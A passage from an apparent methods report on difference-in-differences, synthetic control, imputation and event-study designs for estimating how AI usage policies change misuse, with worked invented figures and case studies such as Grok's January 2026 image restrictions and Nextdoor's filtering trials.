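| + the time already spent under the policy makes no difference | A weighted average, over weeks, of the effect of being under the policy |
| + the effect is the same in every week | That single effect |

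Randomizing the start dates doesn't guarantee any of the added assumptions. Users may react to an announcement no matter how the company chose the dates. Athey and Imbens call the third row's assumption very strong. It would often fail on an AI platform, because bans accumulate and users need time to learn new rules. Athey and Imbens consider it more plausible when each period contains different people, which might be the case if misuse comes mainly from accounts opened the same week.

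Athey and Imbens also prove that, if nothing else distinguishes the groups, an analyst cannot tell from the data whether the dates were random. The analyst therefore needs the company's record of how it chose the dates, ideally written before the rollout.

### A staggered launch on Change.org

The petition site Change.org offers an example of a staggered rollout with good public data, though it rolled out a product feature rather than a rule. In 2023 it added a tool that drafts petitions with a language model. The United States, Britain and Canada got full access on 2 October, and Australia got it only in late December. In *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2026) used the eleven weeks in between to estimate the tool's effect, with Australia as the comparison group.

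They reduced about 279,000 petitions to one figure per country and week, such as the median length, and ran the regression with a constant for each country and each week. The before period was 65 weeks long. They left out the next 26 weeks, when the company was testing the tool on some users in the early countries, because they could not tell which users had it. The after period was the eleven weeks of unequal access.

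The tool made the median petition about 54 words longer, an increase of 49%. The share of petitions that received a comment within 30 days fell by an estimated 2.5 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 6.4 points to a rise of 1.3, so the tool may have had no effect on comments.

Much of the study's credibility comes from checks on the comparison group. New Zealand and India also got the tool late, but Corpus and colleagues left them out of the main analysis because their petition trends before the launch were not similar enough to those in the early countries. Even Australia was unsuitable for one outcome, the number of people writing petitions, which had followed a different trend there, so the researchers used a forecast based on earlier data instead. An AI developer could run into the same problem if two regions had parallel misuse rates but very different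 growth in accounts.

The study also measured the effect of having access to the tool, whether or not people used it. For a usage policy, this corresponds to the effect of being covered by the rules, including on people who never read them.

The design still has two weaknesses. The late group is a single country, and leaving out the test period puts six months between the last "before" week and the first "after" week. Anything that changed petitions in Australia but not elsewhere during those months would count as an effect of the tool. Such a change could hardly explain a 49% jump in length, but it could hide or create a shift of two or three points in comments.

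### Grok in January 2026

Elon Musk's company xAI, for example, tightened access to its chatbot Grok in stages because of a surge in misuse. On the social network X, users can address the chatbot publicly as @Grok and get an image in reply. In December 2025, more and more of them asked it to undress people in photographs that others had posted.

In *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the European nonprofit AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) analysed 20,000 images that @Grok made for about 8,500 users between 25 December and 1 January. An AI model labelled 53% of the images as showing people in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis. This is only a proxy for misuse, since some of those people may have consented. Other counts used different definitions. The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that at least 41% of posts contained sexualised images of women, and cited a Center for Countering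 Digital Hate estimate of 65% that also included men and children.

On 9 January, X limited image generation to paying subscribers after a week of public condemnation and pressure from several governments (Nolan, 2026, *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation*). But according to TechSpot (2026), the limit only stopped free users from making requests in public replies to the chatbot, and they could still edit images on X's desktop site or by long-pressing a picture in the app. The standalone Grok app also remained open to people without a subscription, Bloomberg reported the same day (*XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content*, 2026).

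Governments then added their own blocks. Kapoor (2026), in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*, reports that Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia on 11 January, while AI Forensics dates both blocks to 12 January. On 14 January (15 January in AI Forensics' timeline), X announced that the Grok account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. X also said it would block users from generating such images in places where they are illegal.

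By then the images had changed. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that on 13–14 January fewer than 10% of @Grok's images showed people in minimal attire. The standalone service was still more permissive. Matthews (2026) reports that Bouchaud told Wired that Grok.com could still produce photorealistic nudity, and Landers, Cuevas and Craig reported on 16 January that the service was still making explicit images, in *Musk's Grok AI faces more scrutiny after generating sexual deepfake images*.

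These figures are good evidence that @Grok's public output changed sharply within two weeks. X's restrictions were probably the main cause because the fall was so steep, though interest in the trend may also have been fading. It is much harder to tell which restriction was responsible. The announcement of 14 January came too late to have caused the fall, but X may have switched on the safeguards before announcing them, and AI Forensics interprets the fall as a sign of new safeguards.

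The limit to subscribers could also have produced the fall without changing anyone's behaviour or the model's. AI Forensics reports that verified users, who have a paid subscription, accounted for 22% of generations before 9 January and virtually all of them afterwards. Write v for the share of minimal-attire images among verified users before the limit, and u for the share among everyone else. Then:

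0.22 × v + 0.78 × u = 53%

If v was 10%, u must have been about 65%. Removing the free users would then have lowered the overall share from 53% to 10% even if no subscriber had changed their behavior. The published figures can't rule this explanation out, because AI Forensics does not give v. Such a large gap between the two kinds of user may seem unlikely, though, and one prominent victim told Nolan that many of the accounts targeting her were verified.

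X could settle the question with its own records by following only accounts that were already paying before 9 January, since some people who subscribed later may have paid to keep making these images. If those earlier subscribers' share fell too, the change in who could generate images would not be the explanation.

The staging does not provide a usable comparison group. Free users produced no images in public replies after 9 January, so they have no rate to measure. The standalone app kept its looser rules, but people who lost access on X were likely to move there. A comparison between countries with and without the legal block would start on 14 January, when the share had already fallen below 10%.

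### When everyone starts on the same day

If a policy takes effect everywhere at once, as Anthropic's did in November 2026, the simplest option is to project the earlier trend forward. Researchers call this an interrupted time series. Suppose misuse in an app had been falling by 0.5 per 10,000 conversations each week and stood at 12.0 in the last week before the policy. If the trend had continued, the rate would have been 11.0 two weeks later. If the actual rate is 9.0, the estimated effect is −2.0, whereas a plain before-and-after comparison would give −3.0.

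A recent study of warnings on Ahmia, a search engine for the dark web, applies this method to daily totals much like a developer's telemetry. Ahmia blocks searches for terms linked to child sexual abuse material and shows a page that offers help instead. On 1 September 2025 it replaced that page with a set of redesigned warnings. Ó Ciardha, Scanlan and colleagues (2026), in *Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking*, compared the 70 days before the change with the 70 days after it, a period with 19.6 million searches. Their model has this form:

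log(pₜ / (1 − pₜ)) = b₀ + b₁ × t + b₂ × Aₜ + b₃ × Aₜ × (t − t₀) + day of the week

pₜ is the share of searches on day t that triggered a warning, t₀ is the launch day, and Aₜ is 0 before the launch and 1 from launch day onward. The coefficient b₁ measures the trend before the launch, b₂ an immediate jump at the launch, and b₃ the change in trend afterwards. The model uses the log of the odds because a share cannot go below 0% or above 100%.

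The study found no clear change in warning-triggering searches. The odds at launch were 0.92 times those the earlier trend predicted, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.75 to 1.13, and the trend did not clearly change either. The raw share was 15.83% before and 15.84% after.

This is weaker evidence of no effect than one might expect from 19.6 million searches. From a starting level of about 15.8%, the interval allows for an immediate change to anywhere between 12.4% and 17.5%. The model uses only 140 days of data, and shocks that last several days reduce the information further. The outcome also includes every user's first blocked search, which the warning could not have prevented because the user had not seen it yet. Ahmia doesn't track users, so the researchers could not count repeat searches separately. Ó Ciardha and colleagues mention a study of a changed Google warning that could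 count repeats, and it found fewer repeat triggers within a search session.

Clicks on the help links, by contrast, rose from 8.73% of warnings to 15.67%. But Ahmia had also simplified the page's layout on the same day, and a concurrent change like this distorts an interrupted time series. The new set included a neutral message, and on every tenth day the site chose among all the messages at random. On those days, the neutral message drew clicks 12.17% of the time. So about half of the rise probably came from the new layout and other changes that all the messages shared, which the time series alone could not have shown.

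A developer that launches a model three days before its policy has the same problem. In weekly data, the launch and the policy change may fall in the same week, and b₂ then measures their joint effect. Daily data would include three days with the new model and the old policy, but that is too short a period to establish the model's effect, especially if users are still trying it out.

### Building a comparison group from several others

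When only one group adopts a policy, a weighted average of several comparison groups may match its earlier path better than any single one does. In the synthetic control method, the analyst chooses the weights, which must be zero or more and add up to one, so that the average follows the treated group as closely as possible before the policy.

Suppose the misuse rate before the policy was 12.0 in the treated app and 10.0 and 15.0 in two other products. Weighting those two products by 0.6 and 0.4 gives a synthetic app with the same rate as the treated one, since 0.6 × 10.0 + 0.4 × 15.0 = 12.0. If their rates then fall to 8.5 and 13.0, the synthetic app's rate falls to 10.3. If the treated app's rate falls to 9.0, the estimated effect is 9.0 − 10.3 = −1.3. The weights should reproduce the treated app's rate over many earlier weeks, because a single week is easy to match.

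*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) uses this method where a rule applied to a whole site at once. The US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which bans publishing intimate images without consent, on 28 April 2025. A week later MrDeepfakes, one of the best-known sites for sexual deepfakes, shut down. The study compares the deepfake sections of three other sites with sections of the same sites for other pornography.

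Deepfake activity went up. On one site, the relevant section received on average 737 more posts a week than its synthetic counterpart over the following 23 weeks. To judge whether chance could explain this, the researchers repeated the analysis on each of the other sections as if it had been the treated one. They then ranked all the sections by how large the gap between each section and its synthetic version was after the date, relative to the gap before it. The deepfake section ranked first of 27, which gives a p-value of 1/27, or 0.037. On 4chan, the comparison involved only ten sections, so the p-value could not have been lower than 0.1 however large the effect.

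The vote and the shutdown were only a week apart, so the method can't separate their effects, and the researchers treat them as one event. The rise on the first site had also begun before either. When the researchers moved the start date back to 16 March, a deadline under Britain's Online Safety Act, the average gap was still 763 posts. That suggests the increase was real, but users may have been anticipating the American law or reacting to the British one.

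A developer could likewise compare kinds of misuse whose rules changed with kinds whose rules stayed the same. This would remove influences that affect all misuse equally, such as general growth in harmless traffic. But it would not remove the effect of a new model's cybersecurity safeguards, which would lower requests for malware much more than requests for, say, romance scams. The analyst would have to leave malware out of the comparison or study a policy that took effect when less else was changing.

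### Comparing groups by how much the policy affects them

A policy that takes effect for everyone on the same day can still affect some groups more than others. For instance, Anthropic's new rule on connecting Claude to dangerous hardware matters to a robotics firm but hardly at all to a translation agency. In an exposure design, researchers test whether misuse changed more in the groups where more activity fell under the new rules.

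In a hypothetical example, newly restricted uses made up 10% of conversations in customer group A before the policy and 2% in group B. After the policy, misuse falls by 2.0 per 10,000 in A and by 1.2 in B. The fall is 0.8 larger in A, where exposure was 8 percentage points higher, so the estimated effect is a fall of 0.1 per percentage point of exposure. This gives an estimated policy effect of −1.0 in A and −0.2 in B, and the remaining fall of 1.0 in each group is attributed to other causes.

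The calculation assumes parallel trends and an effect proportional to exposure. If the announcement also made all customers more careful, regardless of their exposure, that part of the effect would be counted among the "other causes". Analysts also have to measure exposure before the announcement, because customers may drop a restricted use as soon as they hear of the rule.

### Holding some users back at random

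The most reliable solution is for the developer to withhold the change from a randomly chosen share of users for a while and use them as a comparison group. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports two such trials on the neighbourhood network Nextdoor, each with 50,000 users who had offensive content filtered out and 50,000 who did not.

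The first trial, in 2022, enrolled users in five waves and hid comments that another member had reported and a model had rated as likely to break the rules. This reduced views of offensive comments by only 12%, since people had often seen a comment before anyone reported it. The second trial, which began in November 2023, scored posts and comments almost as soon as users wrote them and reduced views of offensive posts by 95%. In both trials, the researchers found no significant effect on how often people visited, how much they posted, or how much offensive content they wrote themselves.

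The figures for visits in the first trial show why the held-back group was necessary:

| Average sessions per user | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive comments filtered | 23.43 | 25.27 | +1.84 |
| Nothing filtered | 23.02 | 24.99 | +1.97 |
| Difference-in-differences | | | −0.13 |

The trial enrolled people when they visited a page with an offensive comment, so both groups were unusually active at the start of the "after" period. Without the second row, Nextdoor might have mistakenly concluded that filtering increased visits by 8%.

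The null result for offensive writing is less firm than the one for visits because offensive writing was rare. In the first trial, users averaged about 0.012 offensive comments after enrolment. The researchers calculate that each trial could reliably detect effects as small as 0.02 standard deviations. For offensive comments, that is more than half of the average, so a reduction of a quarter could easily have gone undetected.

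Nextdoor also did not tell users that it was filtering anything. Grüning and Katsaros contrast this with an earlier study on Facebook. In that study, people became less likely to post similar comments after the company removed theirs and notified them, while silent filtering had no significant effect. A usage policy that users hear about may therefore work differently from a filter they never notice.

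A developer can't easily keep some users from learning about a public policy, since everyone can read it and the press will report on it. But it can randomise the parts that reach users individually, such as the email about the new rules, a warning after a first violation, or the date on which stricter enforcement begins. It should randomise business customers by organisation, because colleagues will talk about an email that only some of them received. A company could reasonably withhold a reminder about labelling automated content from a random tenth of its users, but no responsible company would leave them with weaker safeguards against biological weapons to measure the difference.

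## Estimating the effect when groups start at different dates

With two groups and two periods, an analyst can estimate the policy's effect from four misuse rates with three subtractions. A staggered rollout produces many more rates, and the analyst has to choose which groups to compare in which weeks. For decades, most researchers used a regression that determined these comparisons automatically. This works if the policy has the same effect in every week. If the effect grows over time, the regression can estimate that the policy increased misuse even though it reduced misuse in every group.

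### The standard regression

The two-way fixed effects regression has this form:

R(g,t) = a(g) + b(t) + β × D(g,t) + error

R(g,t) is the misuse rate of group g in period t. The constant a(g) lets each group have its own level of misuse, and b(t) accounts for anything that changes all groups' rates equally in a period. D(g,t) is 1 if the group is under the policy in that period and 0 if not, and β is meant to be the policy's effect. With two groups and two periods, β is exactly the difference-in-differences estimate, so the regression seemed a natural extension to more complicated rollouts. A fifth of the empirical articles that the *American Economic Review* published between 2010 and 2012 used a regression of this kind, according to *Two-way fixed effects estimators with heterogeneous treatment effects* (de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille, 2018).

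Suppose a policy starts in period 2 for an early group and in period 3 for a late group of the same size. The policy cuts misuse by 1.0 per 10,000 conversations in a group's first period under it and by 4.0 in the second, perhaps because bans accumulate. Without the policy, misuse would have fallen by 1.0 per period in both groups.

| Misuse per 10,000 conversations (invented figures) | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
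|---|---|---|---|
| Early group, recorded | 12.0 | 10.0 | 6.0 |
| Early group, without the policy | 12.0 | 11.0 | 10.0 |
| Late group, recorded | 10.0 | 9.0 | 7.0 |
| Late group, without the policy | 10.0 | 9.0 | 8.0 |

The policy covers three cells, where a cell is one group in one period. Its effects are −1.0 and −4.0 in the early group and −1.0 in the late group, an average of −2.0. But the regression gives β = +0.5, as if the policy had increased misuse.

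In this example, β is the average of two difference-in-differences estimates:

Early group's start: (10.0 − 12.0) − (9.0 − 10.0) = −1.0
Late group's start: (7.0 − 9.0) − (6.0 − 10.0) = +2.0
β = (−1.0 + 2.0) / 2 = +0.5

The calculation for the early group's start is sound, because the late group was not yet under the policy. The calculation for the late group's start uses the early group as the comparison, although it was under the policy in both periods. The early group's D stays at 1 from period 2 to period 3, and the model has a single β for all treated cells, so it attributes any change in that group's rate to causes other than the policy. The early group's rate fell by 4.0, of which 1.0 was the general trend and 3.0 was the policy's growing effect. Subtracting the whole 4.0 fall from the late group's change makes a reduction look like an increase. Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess (2023),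 in *Revisiting Event Study Designs*, call this use of an already treated group a "forbidden comparison".

### How the regression weights each effect

The same result can be written as a weighted sum of the three effects. For groups of equal size, the weights come from this quantity:

u(g,t) = D(g,t) − (share of periods in which group g is treated) − (share of groups treated in period t) + (share of all cells treated)

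The weight of a treated cell is its u divided by the sum of u over all treated cells.

| Treated cell | u | Weight | Effect | Weight × effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early group, period 2 | 1 − 2/3 − 1/2 + 1/2 = 1/3 | 1 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Early group, period 3 | 1 − 2/3 − 1 + 1/2 = −1/6 | −1/2 | −4.0 | +2.0 |
| Late group, period 3 | 1 − 1/3 − 1 + 1/2 = 1/6 | 1/2 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Sum | 1/3 | 1 | | +0.5 |

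The largest reduction has a negative weight, so a larger long-run reduction in misuse would make the policy look even worse. If the early group's second-period effect were −6.0 instead of −4.0, β would be +1.5.

*Two-stage differences in differences* (Gardner, 2021) explains why long-running effects get less weight in the regression estimate. The early group spends two of its three periods under the policy, so the regression attributes much of its low misuse to a(g), the group's supposedly permanent level. All groups are under the policy in period 3, so the regression also attributes part of the reduction to b(t), the general conditions of that period.

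The negative weight causes no bias if the effect is the same in every cell. With an effect of −2.0 in all three cells, the weights give −2.0 + 1.0 − 1.0 = −2.0. The effect can also differ between groups, as long as it stays constant over time within each one. The regression then gives an average of the groups' effects without negative weights, as de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille's later survey, *Two-Way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2021), points out. The survey adds that constant effects over time are often implausible, and this applies to usage policies too.

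An effect that fades produces the opposite error. If the policy cuts misuse by 4.0 in a group's first period and by only 1.0 in its second, the regression gives −4.0 + 0.5 − 2.0 = −5.5, a larger cut than any of the actual effects. Borusyak and colleagues found an error of this kind in research on how much of a tax rebate American households spend. Spending rose right after the rebate arrived and quickly returned to normal. An earlier study had used a regression that gave too much weight to the first week and negative weight to some later ones. A method that avoids this problem cut the estimated share of the rebate spent in the first quarter by about half.

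Choosing the start dates at random doesn't solve the problem either. If both groups in the example respond to the policy in the same way, a coin toss that swapped their start dates would leave the weights unchanged, and β would still be +0.5.

### What a never-treated group changes

Adding a third group that never comes under the policy gives the regression an untreated group to compare with the late group in period 3. The third group's misuse rate follows the general trend, from 11.0 to 10.0 to 9.0. The weights improve as this group gets larger.

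| Size of never-treated group | Weight: early, period 2 | Weight: early, period 3 | Weight: late, period 3 | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | −1/2 | 1/2 | +0.5 |
| Equal to each other group | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | −1.0 |
| Twice as large | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | −1.3 |
| Extremely large | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | −1.75 |

With three equal groups, the estimate has the right sign but is only half the true average of −2.0. The regression gives no weight to the reduction of 4.0. Even a very large never-treated group doesn't bring the estimate to −2.0, because the regression still gives less weight to each period of a group that has been under the policy longer.

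Borusyak and colleagues prove that there are no negative weights exactly when never-treated groups have at least as many group-weeks before the first start date as later adopters have untreated group-weeks from that date onward. If ten equal groups start one week apart, the later adopters have 1 + 2 + … + 9 = 45 untreated group-weeks. Matching that would take 45 weeks of data from before the first start date with one never-treated group, or nine weeks with five.

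An analyst can compute the weights before looking at any outcome, because they depend only on start dates and group sizes. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille also suggest a check that uses the estimate. The analyst scales the weights to average 1, which gives 3, −1.5 and 1.5 in the two-group example, and divides the absolute value of β by their standard deviation. The result, 0.5 / 1.87 = 0.27, is the smallest standard deviation of the effects across treated cells at which the true average could have the opposite sign to β. A standard deviation of 0.27 per 10,000 would not be unusual for a new policy, so the analyst should not trust the plus sign. The actual standard deviation in the example is 1.4.

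### Estimating each group and week separately

The most direct repair is to make only the valid comparisons and average the results afterwards. Callaway and Sant'Anna (2018), in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods*, name each group after the period g in which it starts and define ATT(g,t) as the policy's average effect on that group in period t. If parallel trends holds, the effect is:

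ATT(g,t) = [R(g,t) − R(g,g−1)] − [R(C,t) − R(C,g−1)]

The baseline is always the last period before the group started. C is a comparison group that is still untreated in period t. It can consist of never-treated groups only, or also include those that start later. With the never-treated group as C, the example gives:

ATT(2,2) = (10.0 − 12.0) − (10.0 − 11.0) = −1.0
ATT(2,3) = (6.0 − 12.0) − (9.0 − 11.0) = −4.0
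ATT(3,3) = (7.0 − 9.0) − (9.0 − 10.0) = −1.0

All three effects are correct. A rollout with twelve groups and thirty weeks would produce hundreds of such numbers, so the analyst also needs a way to average them. Callaway and Sant'Anna describe several ways to do this.

| How to average (equal groups) | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All treated cells equally | (−1.0 − 4.0 − 1.0) / 3 | −2.0 |
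| Within each group, then across groups | (−2.5 − 1.0) / 2 | −1.75 |
| By time spent under the policy | (−1.0 − 4.0) / 2 | −2.5 |
| Within each period, then across periods | (−1.0 − 2.5) / 2 | −1.75 |

These are all legitimate averages of the same effects. Weighting all cells equally gives more influence to groups that started early, because they have more treated weeks. This is a problem if the developer started with the groups where it expected the policy to work best. In that case, Callaway and Sant'Anna recommend averaging within each group first. Averaging by time under the policy better shows how an effect builds up, but here the second-period figure comes from the early group alone. The analyst should choose among these averages before seeing the results.

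The method can also adjust for differences between the groups. Suppose business accounts produce 80% of conversations in the early group but only 20% in the comparison group. In the comparison group, misuse fell by 0.5 among business accounts and by 2.0 among free accounts, so its overall rate fell by about 1.7, mostly because of the free accounts. Giving each of its business conversations a weight of 4 and each free one a weight of 1/4 matches the early group's mix, and the fall becomes 0.8. If the early group's rate fell by 2.0, the estimated effect changes from −0.3 to −1.2. This adjustment requires parallel trends only among accounts of the same type.

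Callaway and Sant'Anna's method doesn't guarantee a good comparison group. They tried it on US states that raised their minimum wage at different dates between 2001 and 2007. A two-way fixed effects regression with separate year effects for each region showed no loss of teenage employment. Their method, adjusted for differences between the places it compared, did show a loss. But their test still found evidence that trends had not been parallel before the increases, and they advise caution about the result.

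### Filling in the missing rates

Another repair estimates what each treated cell would have looked like without the policy. Borusyak and colleagues call it imputation, and Gardner developed a version in two stages. The steps are:

1. Fit R(g,t) = a(g) + b(t) using only untreated cells.
2. For each treated cell, subtract the fitted rate from the recorded one: effect(g,t) = R(g,t) − a(g) − b(t).
3. Average these effects with whatever weights suit the question.

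In the example, the untreated cells are the early group in period 1, the late group in periods 1 and 2, and the never-treated group throughout. The groups start at 12.0, 10.0 and 11.0 respectively, and untreated rates generally fall by 1.0 per period. The fitted rates for the treated cells are therefore 11.0 and 10.0 in the early group and 8.0 in the late group. Subtracting these from the recorded rates again gives −1.0, −4.0 and −1.0, with an average of −2.0. Gardner's second stage regresses the differences from step 2 on the policy indicator and also gives −2.0.

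The two repairs agree here because the invented data contain no noise. With real data they can differ, because Callaway and Sant'Anna's formula uses a single baseline period while imputation uses every period before the policy. Suppose a group's misuse rate was 12.0 for four weeks, rose by chance to 13.0 in the last week before the policy, and then returned to 12.0, while a large comparison group stayed level. Callaway and Sant'Anna's formula compares the final 12.0 with 13.0 and gives an effect of −1.0. Imputation compares it with the five-week average of 12.2 and gives −0.2, which is closer to the true effect of zero.

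The gain in precision can be large. In the tax rebate study, one version of Callaway and Sant'Anna's estimator gave confidence intervals about 1.5 times as long as those from imputation, and another gave intervals 2 to 3.5 times as long. But using the older weeks is only valid if parallel trends held in those weeks too. If a group's user base was changing quickly two months before the policy, a single recent baseline may be safer.

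The new estimators let the policy's effect vary freely between groups and weeks, but they still assume that, without the policy, each group's misuse rate would equal a group constant plus a period constant. Arkhangelsky and Imbens (2024), in *Causal Models for Longitudinal and Panel Data*, consider that assumption unrealistically strong. On an AI platform, it is most doubtful when groups have very different levels of misuse, because a general decline may then lower their rates by the same percentage rather than by the same amount.

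### Effects that no estimator can recover

Without the never-treated group, we can estimate only one of the three effects in the example. The late group is still untreated in period 2, so both methods give −1.0 for the early group's effect in that period. In period 3, every group is under the policy, so Callaway and Sant'Anna's formula has no comparison group, and imputation has no untreated cell from which to estimate b(3).

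From period 1 to period 3, misuse fell by 6.0 in the early group and by 3.0 in the late group, so the effect in period 3 was 3.0 larger in the early group. But effects of −4.0 in the early group and −1.0 in the late group fit the records as well as −3.0 and 0.0, or −5.0 and −2.0. To choose among these pairs, we would need to know how much misuse would have fallen in period 3 without the policy, and both groups had the policy by then. A regression with a separate coefficient for each week since the start may still produce an estimate, but that estimate relies on the assumption that both groups respond in the same way.

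Baker and colleagues therefore recommend dropping all data from the last group's start date onward. That group then serves as the never-treated group in the remaining periods. The Change.org study in effect did this by stopping before Australia got the writing tool. Since the other countries had all started together, its regression included no forbidden comparisons.

The time between the first and last start dates also limits how long the analyst can follow an effect. If the first group starts in week 1 and the last in week 8, the analyst can estimate the effect only for a group's first seven weeks under the policy, and the estimate for the seventh week comes only from the first group. The analyst can't measure later changes, such as users finding ways around the rules after three months. To measure the effect after three months, a developer has to leave some group out of the policy for more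 than three months.

### How often the choice of estimator matters

The example was chosen to make the regression fail, and negative weights make up a quarter of the total absolute weight. Two studies from November 2026 measured how often published research has this problem. *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?* (Hull, 2026) used AI agents to search ten economics journals for staggered designs with public data, and re-estimated 1,430 specifications (individual regressions) from 116 papers. *Do Modern Difference-in-Differences Estimators Change Published Findings in Business Research?* (Proserpio, 2026) applied nearly the same procedure to 355 specifications from 40 papers in two business journals.

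| | Hull, economics | Proserpio, business |
|---|---|---|
| Sign flips, group-by-week averaging | 14.9% | 25.1% |
| Sign flips, imputation | 12.0% | 18.0% |
| Significant wrong sign, group-by-week averaging | 2.4% | 13.4% |
| Significant wrong sign, imputation | 0.7% | 11.9% |
| Median share of weight that is negative | 1.4% | 5.4% |
| Average increase in standard errors, group-by-week averaging | 40% | 61% |
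| Average increase in standard errors, imputation | 9% | 30% |

A sign flip means that the regression estimate and the newer estimator's estimate have opposite signs. Many flips are harmless because both estimates are close to zero. The rows on a significant wrong sign are more worrying. They show the modeled probability that the regression gives a statistically significant estimate whose sign is opposite to that of the effect the newer method is designed to measure.

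In economics, that probability is low. Arkhangelsky and Imbens wrote in 2024 that concerns about negative weights "have perhaps been exaggerated", although they too advise against using the regression routinely. Hull's results support this view for typical economics papers, but also show that the newer methods give less precise estimates. With a standard error 40% larger, a study could miss a real but modest fall in misuse.

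But Hull's sample consists of published results, which researchers may have checked against newer methods before publication. For group-by-week averaging, sign flips were 16 percentage points less common in papers published since 2021, after the problem had become well known. Hull also left out comparisons that depended on fewer than ten effective clusters, or in which one cluster had more than a quarter of the influence. (A cluster is a set of observations whose errors may be related, such as all the accounts in one region.) These rules would exclude a rollout across four regions, and might exclude one in which a single app has most of the traffic. *Comparative Evaluation of Difference in Differences Methods for Staggered Adoption Interventions* (Ulloa-Pérez, Bair and colleagues, 2025) found in simulations that newer estimators, too, performed worse when there were few clusters.

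Proserpio's percentages are less certain than Hull's, because the main comparisons use only 28 or 29 papers. The 11.9% for imputation has a standard error of 7.3 percentage points. The sign-flip rates are steadier, staying between 21.3% and 26.7% for group-by-week averaging and between 15.5% and 19.2% for imputation when any one paper is left out.

The disagreements were concentrated in unbalanced panels, in which some units (such as shops or users) enter or leave during the study, and in designs without never-treated units. In unbalanced panels, the regression's estimates had a correlation of 0.47 with group-by-week averaging and 0.55 with imputation, compared with 0.92 and 0.99 in other data. In designs without never-treated units, the correlations were 0.33 and −0.05, though these came from only five papers. Entry and exit can't fully explain the disagreements, since Proserpio notes that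 the estimators agreed fairly well even in Hull's unbalanced panels. When Proserpio considered the features together, the lack of never-treated units was the clearest predictor of a sign flip under imputation. In Hull's results, too, the share of estimates that flipped sign under imputation was 2 percentage points lower for every additional 10 percentage points of never-treated units.

### Why an AI platform resembles the business studies

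An AI platform is likely to have both of these features. Developers usually want a policy to cover everyone eventually, so there is no never-treated group unless they create one. People also open and abandon accounts all the time, and the platform removes accounts for misuse, which is the outcome the analyst is studying.

Suppose the early group has 10,000 conversations a week from accounts that will stay, with a misuse rate of 8.0 per 10,000, and another 10,000 from accounts that the company will ban when the policy starts, with a rate of 16.0. The group's overall rate is 12.0. After the bans, only the accounts that stayed are left, and their rate is still 8.0. If nothing changes in the comparison group, a method that compares group averages estimates a fall of 4.0. A method with a separate constant for each account compares every account with itself and estimates no change. Both results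 are correct, because the policy removed misusers without changing how anyone else behaved. In Proserpio's study, the regression and imputation mostly compared each unit with itself, while group-by-week averaging used whichever units were present in each period, so the methods could disagree even without negative weights.

An analyst can make this choice unknowingly by accepting a program's default. Proserpio found that one common program for group-by-week effects drops every unit that is missing in any period, while another keeps units that appear in both the baseline period and the period under study. In one dataset, the second program's approach gave an estimate with the opposite sign from the one obtained by averaging over whichever units were present. The first program's default would ruin a study of misuse, because it would drop every account banned during the study.

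Accounts opened after the policy started have no untreated weeks, so neither repair can estimate an effect for them individually. The regression still includes them as always-treated units. Hull found that where the share of such units was 10 percentage points higher, switching to group-by-week averaging flipped the estimate's sign 7.3 percentage points more often. If people create a new account for each scam, most of their accounts would fall into this category.

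Weekly totals for each rollout group avoid much of this trouble. A region or a randomly formed group of accounts stays in the data every week even as accounts come and go, so the regression and both repairs use the same rates. Randomly assigning new accounts to a rollout group when they open keeps them in the study. The estimate then includes changes in behaviour and the removal of misusers, so it measures whether misuse became rarer on the platform rather than whether individual users changed.

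## Following the effect week by week

The average effect over all the weeks under a policy can hide how the effect changed over time. An average fall of 1.0 per 10,000 conversations could be a fall of 1.0 in every week, or a fall of 2.0 that disappeared halfway through. An event study estimates the effect separately for each week, including the weeks before the policy, when there should be no effect.

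### Event time and the reference week

Event time counts weeks from a group's own start date. If group g starts in week g, then calendar week t is its event week e = t − g. Event week 0 is the first under the policy, and event week −1 is the last before it. The event-study regression replaces the single policy indicator with one indicator per event week:

R(g,t) = a(g) + b(t) + sum over all e except −1 of β(e) × D(e,g,t) + error

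D(e,g,t) is 1 if group g is in event week e during week t, and 0 otherwise. It is always 0 for a group that never comes under the policy. The regression leaves out one event week because raising a group's constant by 1 and lowering all its weekly effects by 1 would fit the records equally well. The omitted week, called the reference week, has an effect of zero by definition. *Difference-in-Differences for Policy Evaluation* (2022) describes leaving out only week −1 as the most common practice.

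With a single start date, each β(e) is an ordinary difference-in-differences between week e and the reference week:

β(e) = [T(e) − T(−1)] − [C(e) − C(−1)]

The table applies this to a consumer app that comes under a policy without advance notice, with cloud resellers as the comparison group.

| Event week (invented figures, per 10,000) | App | Resellers | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 11.9 | 10.0 | −0.1 |
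| −4 | 12.2 | 10.0 | +0.2 |
| −3 | 11.8 | 10.0 | −0.2 |
| −2 | 12.1 | 10.0 | +0.1 |
| −1 (reference) | 12.0 | 10.0 | 0 |
| 0 | 10.5 | 9.5 | −1.0 |
| 1 | 9.9 | 9.0 | −1.1 |
| 2 | 9.3 | 8.5 | −1.2 |
| 3 | 8.8 | 8.0 | −1.2 |

For week 3, for example, the calculation is (8.8 − 12.0) − (8.0 − 10.0) = −1.2.

Because nobody knew about the policy before week 0, the estimates for those weeks show how far the two groups drifted apart for reasons other than the policy, including chance. Here they stay within 0.2 of zero and have no clear direction, as one would hope.

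From week 0 onward, the estimates show how the effect changes over time, but only if parallel trends holds from the reference week through the week being estimated. Baker and colleagues point out that long-run effects therefore need stronger assumptions than short-run ones. The week 0 estimate requires the app and the resellers to have moved in parallel for one week, and the week 3 estimate requires four.

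### What different responses would look like

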